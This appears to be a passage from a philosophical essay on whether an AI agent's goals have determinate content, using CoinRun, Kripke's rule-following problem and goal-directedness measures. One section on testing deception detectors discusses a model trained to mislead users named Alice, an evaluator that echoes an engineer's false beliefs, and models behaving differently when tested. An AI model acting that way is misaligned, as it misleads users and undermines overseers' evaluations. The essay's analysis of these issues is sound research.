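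Some behaviour also does not come from any single internal state. In Smith and colleagues' example, a chess program often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not represent discovered attacks, because a general search through possible moves can produce each one. They also describe a program that is an enormous table of stored replies. A CoinRun agent of that kind, with a stored move for every picture, could reach the coin every time without any internal state that represented it. If a goal must be an internal state, this agent has no goal, even though someone could predict its moves well by assuming that it wants the coin.

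### Where the goal came from

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the content of an AI system's output depends on its history and its relations to the world, a kind of view philosophers call externalism. They think that looking inside the network is therefore the wrong way to find out what its states are about, just as nobody would discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads, because its value depends on what people do with it.

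Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants. Its programmers trained it on past cases somebody had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and scored it on how well it matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this is what makes its output mean "high risk". They leave open whether the output is about the property that cases with a given label actually share or the property the labeller intended to mark. If the labeller wrongly marked three safe borrowers as high risk, the shared property might be "high risk or one of those three", while the intended property would still be high risk.

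Their idea concerns what a program's outputs mean, so applying it to an agent's goal is a stretch. In CoinRun, if the goal is whatever the rewarded moments had in common, it could be either the coin or the end of the level, because both were present every time. If the goal is instead what the programmers intended, it is the coin, which implies that the agent that ran past the coin had been pursuing it badly all along.

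Suppose two teams train the same initial network on the same levels, in the same order and with the same random numbers. One team rewards getting the coin and the other rewards reaching the end of the level. The coin is always at the end, so both networks receive the same rewards and finish with the same weights. If the programmers' intentions determine an agent's goal, one agent is pursuing the coin and the other is pursuing the end. No test of the agents could show which is which, so an investigator would have to ask the programmers.

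History is therefore a good guide to what the agent was supposed to do, which is the objective that people trained it towards. It also supplies the standard for mistakes that dispositions couldn't. But it is a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing, if the aim is to predict its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever themselves recommend that, when several accounts of content are available, we choose the one that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. We learn more about where this agent will be in ten seconds from "it goes right" than from "it wants the coin".

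### Agreement in practice

Kripke's Wittgenstein doesn't try to find the fact the sceptic asks for. On his view, we may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with ours in enough cases. If a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer hands them over, that is enough to justify saying they mean the same thing. Somebody who had lived alone since birth could not use words incorrectly in this sense, because whatever seemed right to him would be right.

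A Wittgensteinian proposal for AI alignment builds on this idea. An instruction never fully settles how to apply it, and adding more instructions doesn't solve the problem. People still apply most instructions alike because they have similar psychology, training and culture. Wittgenstein thought the order "leave the room and don't leave the room" confuses us only because nobody has taught us a use for it, and that people could learn to obey it, say by staying in the room and letting their minds wander. On this proposal, more precise rules help but aren't enough. Developers also have to train systems on how people apply rules, and should judge the result by what the systems do, without appealing to goals inside them. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) answers the sceptic similarly, by looking at how people use language within a wider set of norms.

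As advice about training, this fits the CoinRun evidence, where a few levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. It is less convincing as an account of what makes an application correct. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so the whole community might be skadding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) similarly argues that the way people use an expression can explain why a language model handles it correctly in contexts close to its training distribution, but doesn't by itself justify expecting the expression to keep its meaning far outside that distribution.

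Questions that people get wrong are also a problem. If an answer is correct whenever other people are inclined to give it, then the evaluation simulator, which outputs what it predicts the engineer will believe, always counts as correct, and an honest agent that contradicts the engineer's false belief counts as mistaken. A defender could reply that our practices include checking and correcting one another, as astronomers did with Neptune, but this makes the standard depend on what people would say after an investigation they may never carry out.

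### Two arguments that there may be nothing to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It discusses a mouse in a maze with some cheese. We can always add another detail to the description of the mouse's goal, such as whether it wants this piece or any piece, or whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. But many of these details can be tested, for example by swapping one piece for another, and the rest don't make the basic description false. If the mouse follows the cheese whenever it is moved to a different corner, the mouse wants cheese and not corners, even if the description remains vague in other ways.

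They also criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so searching looks no different from wandering at random. This does limit the measure, but the remedy is the same as in CoinRun, which is to observe the system in a situation where the two would look different.

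They also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. In Frege's terms, the two descriptions of her destination differ in sense but share a reference. Both descriptions can be true, and neither depends on the observer.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the weights of such a network determine how it sorts every example. Running it on examples from both tasks would therefore show which task it had learned, unless it also happened to solve the other. The result is good evidence that these classifiers couldn't identify the task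 from the weights, but much weaker evidence that the weights don't contain that information.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious argument is that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" both predict behaviour very well in the training levels. However, if two interpretations disagree about some other situation, a test there can favour one of them. Prediction gives us no reason to choose only when they agree about every situation. Rajcic and Søgaard's overall position is reasonable and much milder than their title, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

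Smith and colleagues' argument comes from the problem of testing deception detectors. Researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the system believes and wants. If a model has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it may be trying to mislead her, or it may be responding to her name by reflex. In another case, the researchers told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was a different model, Qwen. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they thought the prompt had changed its belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. They add in a footnote that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in the situations we care about, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which set a system has.

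They give much of the reply themselves. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. If it stops or tries something else, it may be responding to what the owner believes. Researchers could similarly tell the model that Alice already knows the right answer. If it was trying to mislead her, it would then have little reason to continue. Any question left after such tests may be as minor as where the man thinks he left his keycard, and a detector doesn't need to answer it.

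The reply is weaker for language models than for dogs, because a prompt meant to test a belief may change that belief, as seems to have happened with Gemini. This makes the facts hard to find, but it isn't evidence that they don't exist.

### If only possible behaviour matters

The deflationary view accepts that some ties are real but holds that they don't matter to safety. A system does harm through its behaviour, so if two descriptions of its goal imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, knowing which is true makes nobody safer. The two identical CoinRun agents are equally dangerous or harmless, whatever their programmers intended.

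Kripke's argument is also less worrying on this view. If a machine has to add doses of 68 and 57 milligrams, a nurse needs to know whether it will print 125 or 5, which is an ordinary question about how the machine works. She doesn't need to know whether printing 5 would be a mistake in addition or a correct answer in "quaddition".

Cappelen and Dever consider a similar view, on which a stop-sign detector's output needn't be about stop signs as long as it is good evidence of them. They ask why we should expect it to stay good evidence. Training ensures only that the detector responds to some property that most of the stop signs in the training photographs had and most of the other things lacked. A few bits of coloured tape that would hardly affect a person's judgment can make such a system fail. They suspect that a theory of when the output is reliable would be close to a theory of content.

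The deflationary view is a claim about which differences matter and doesn't provide a method for finding them. Nobody can observe all of a system's possible behaviour, so any forecast about an untested situation needs some other basis. The short description "it wants the coin" covers millions of levels nobody has run. A deflationist can use this description and evidence about the mechanism, but only as aids to prediction.

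If a system had no one true description of its goal, "I want to reach the coin" and "I want to reduce my distance from the coin to zero" would be equally acceptable reports from an agent that always knew the two were equivalent, even if only one matched what it was computing. Deception would also be harder to discuss, because strategic deception means trying to give somebody a false belief for some purpose. Smith and colleagues allow that researchers could manage without the concept of deception, for instance by measuring whether a model behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested. That might catch most of what matters, but it would not strictly be detecting deception.

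Whether two systems are equivalent also depends on whether their possible behaviour includes what they would do after further training. Suppose two small networks score a situation by multiplying a signal. One has a single weight of 1, and the other multiplies the signal by two weights of 1. They give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. A developer then trains both on the same example, with a signal of 1, and the training step adds 0.1 to every weight. The first network now multiplies its signal by 1.1 and the second by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, so the same training step has changed the second network's behaviour about twice as much.

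Developers who plan to correct a system after releasing it need to know about differences in how systems respond to further training. A deflationist can include these differences by counting what a system would do after further training as part of its possible behaviour. But then two systems that respond identically to every input can still differ in ways that matter to safety, and detecting those differences requires looking inside the systems or retraining copies of them.
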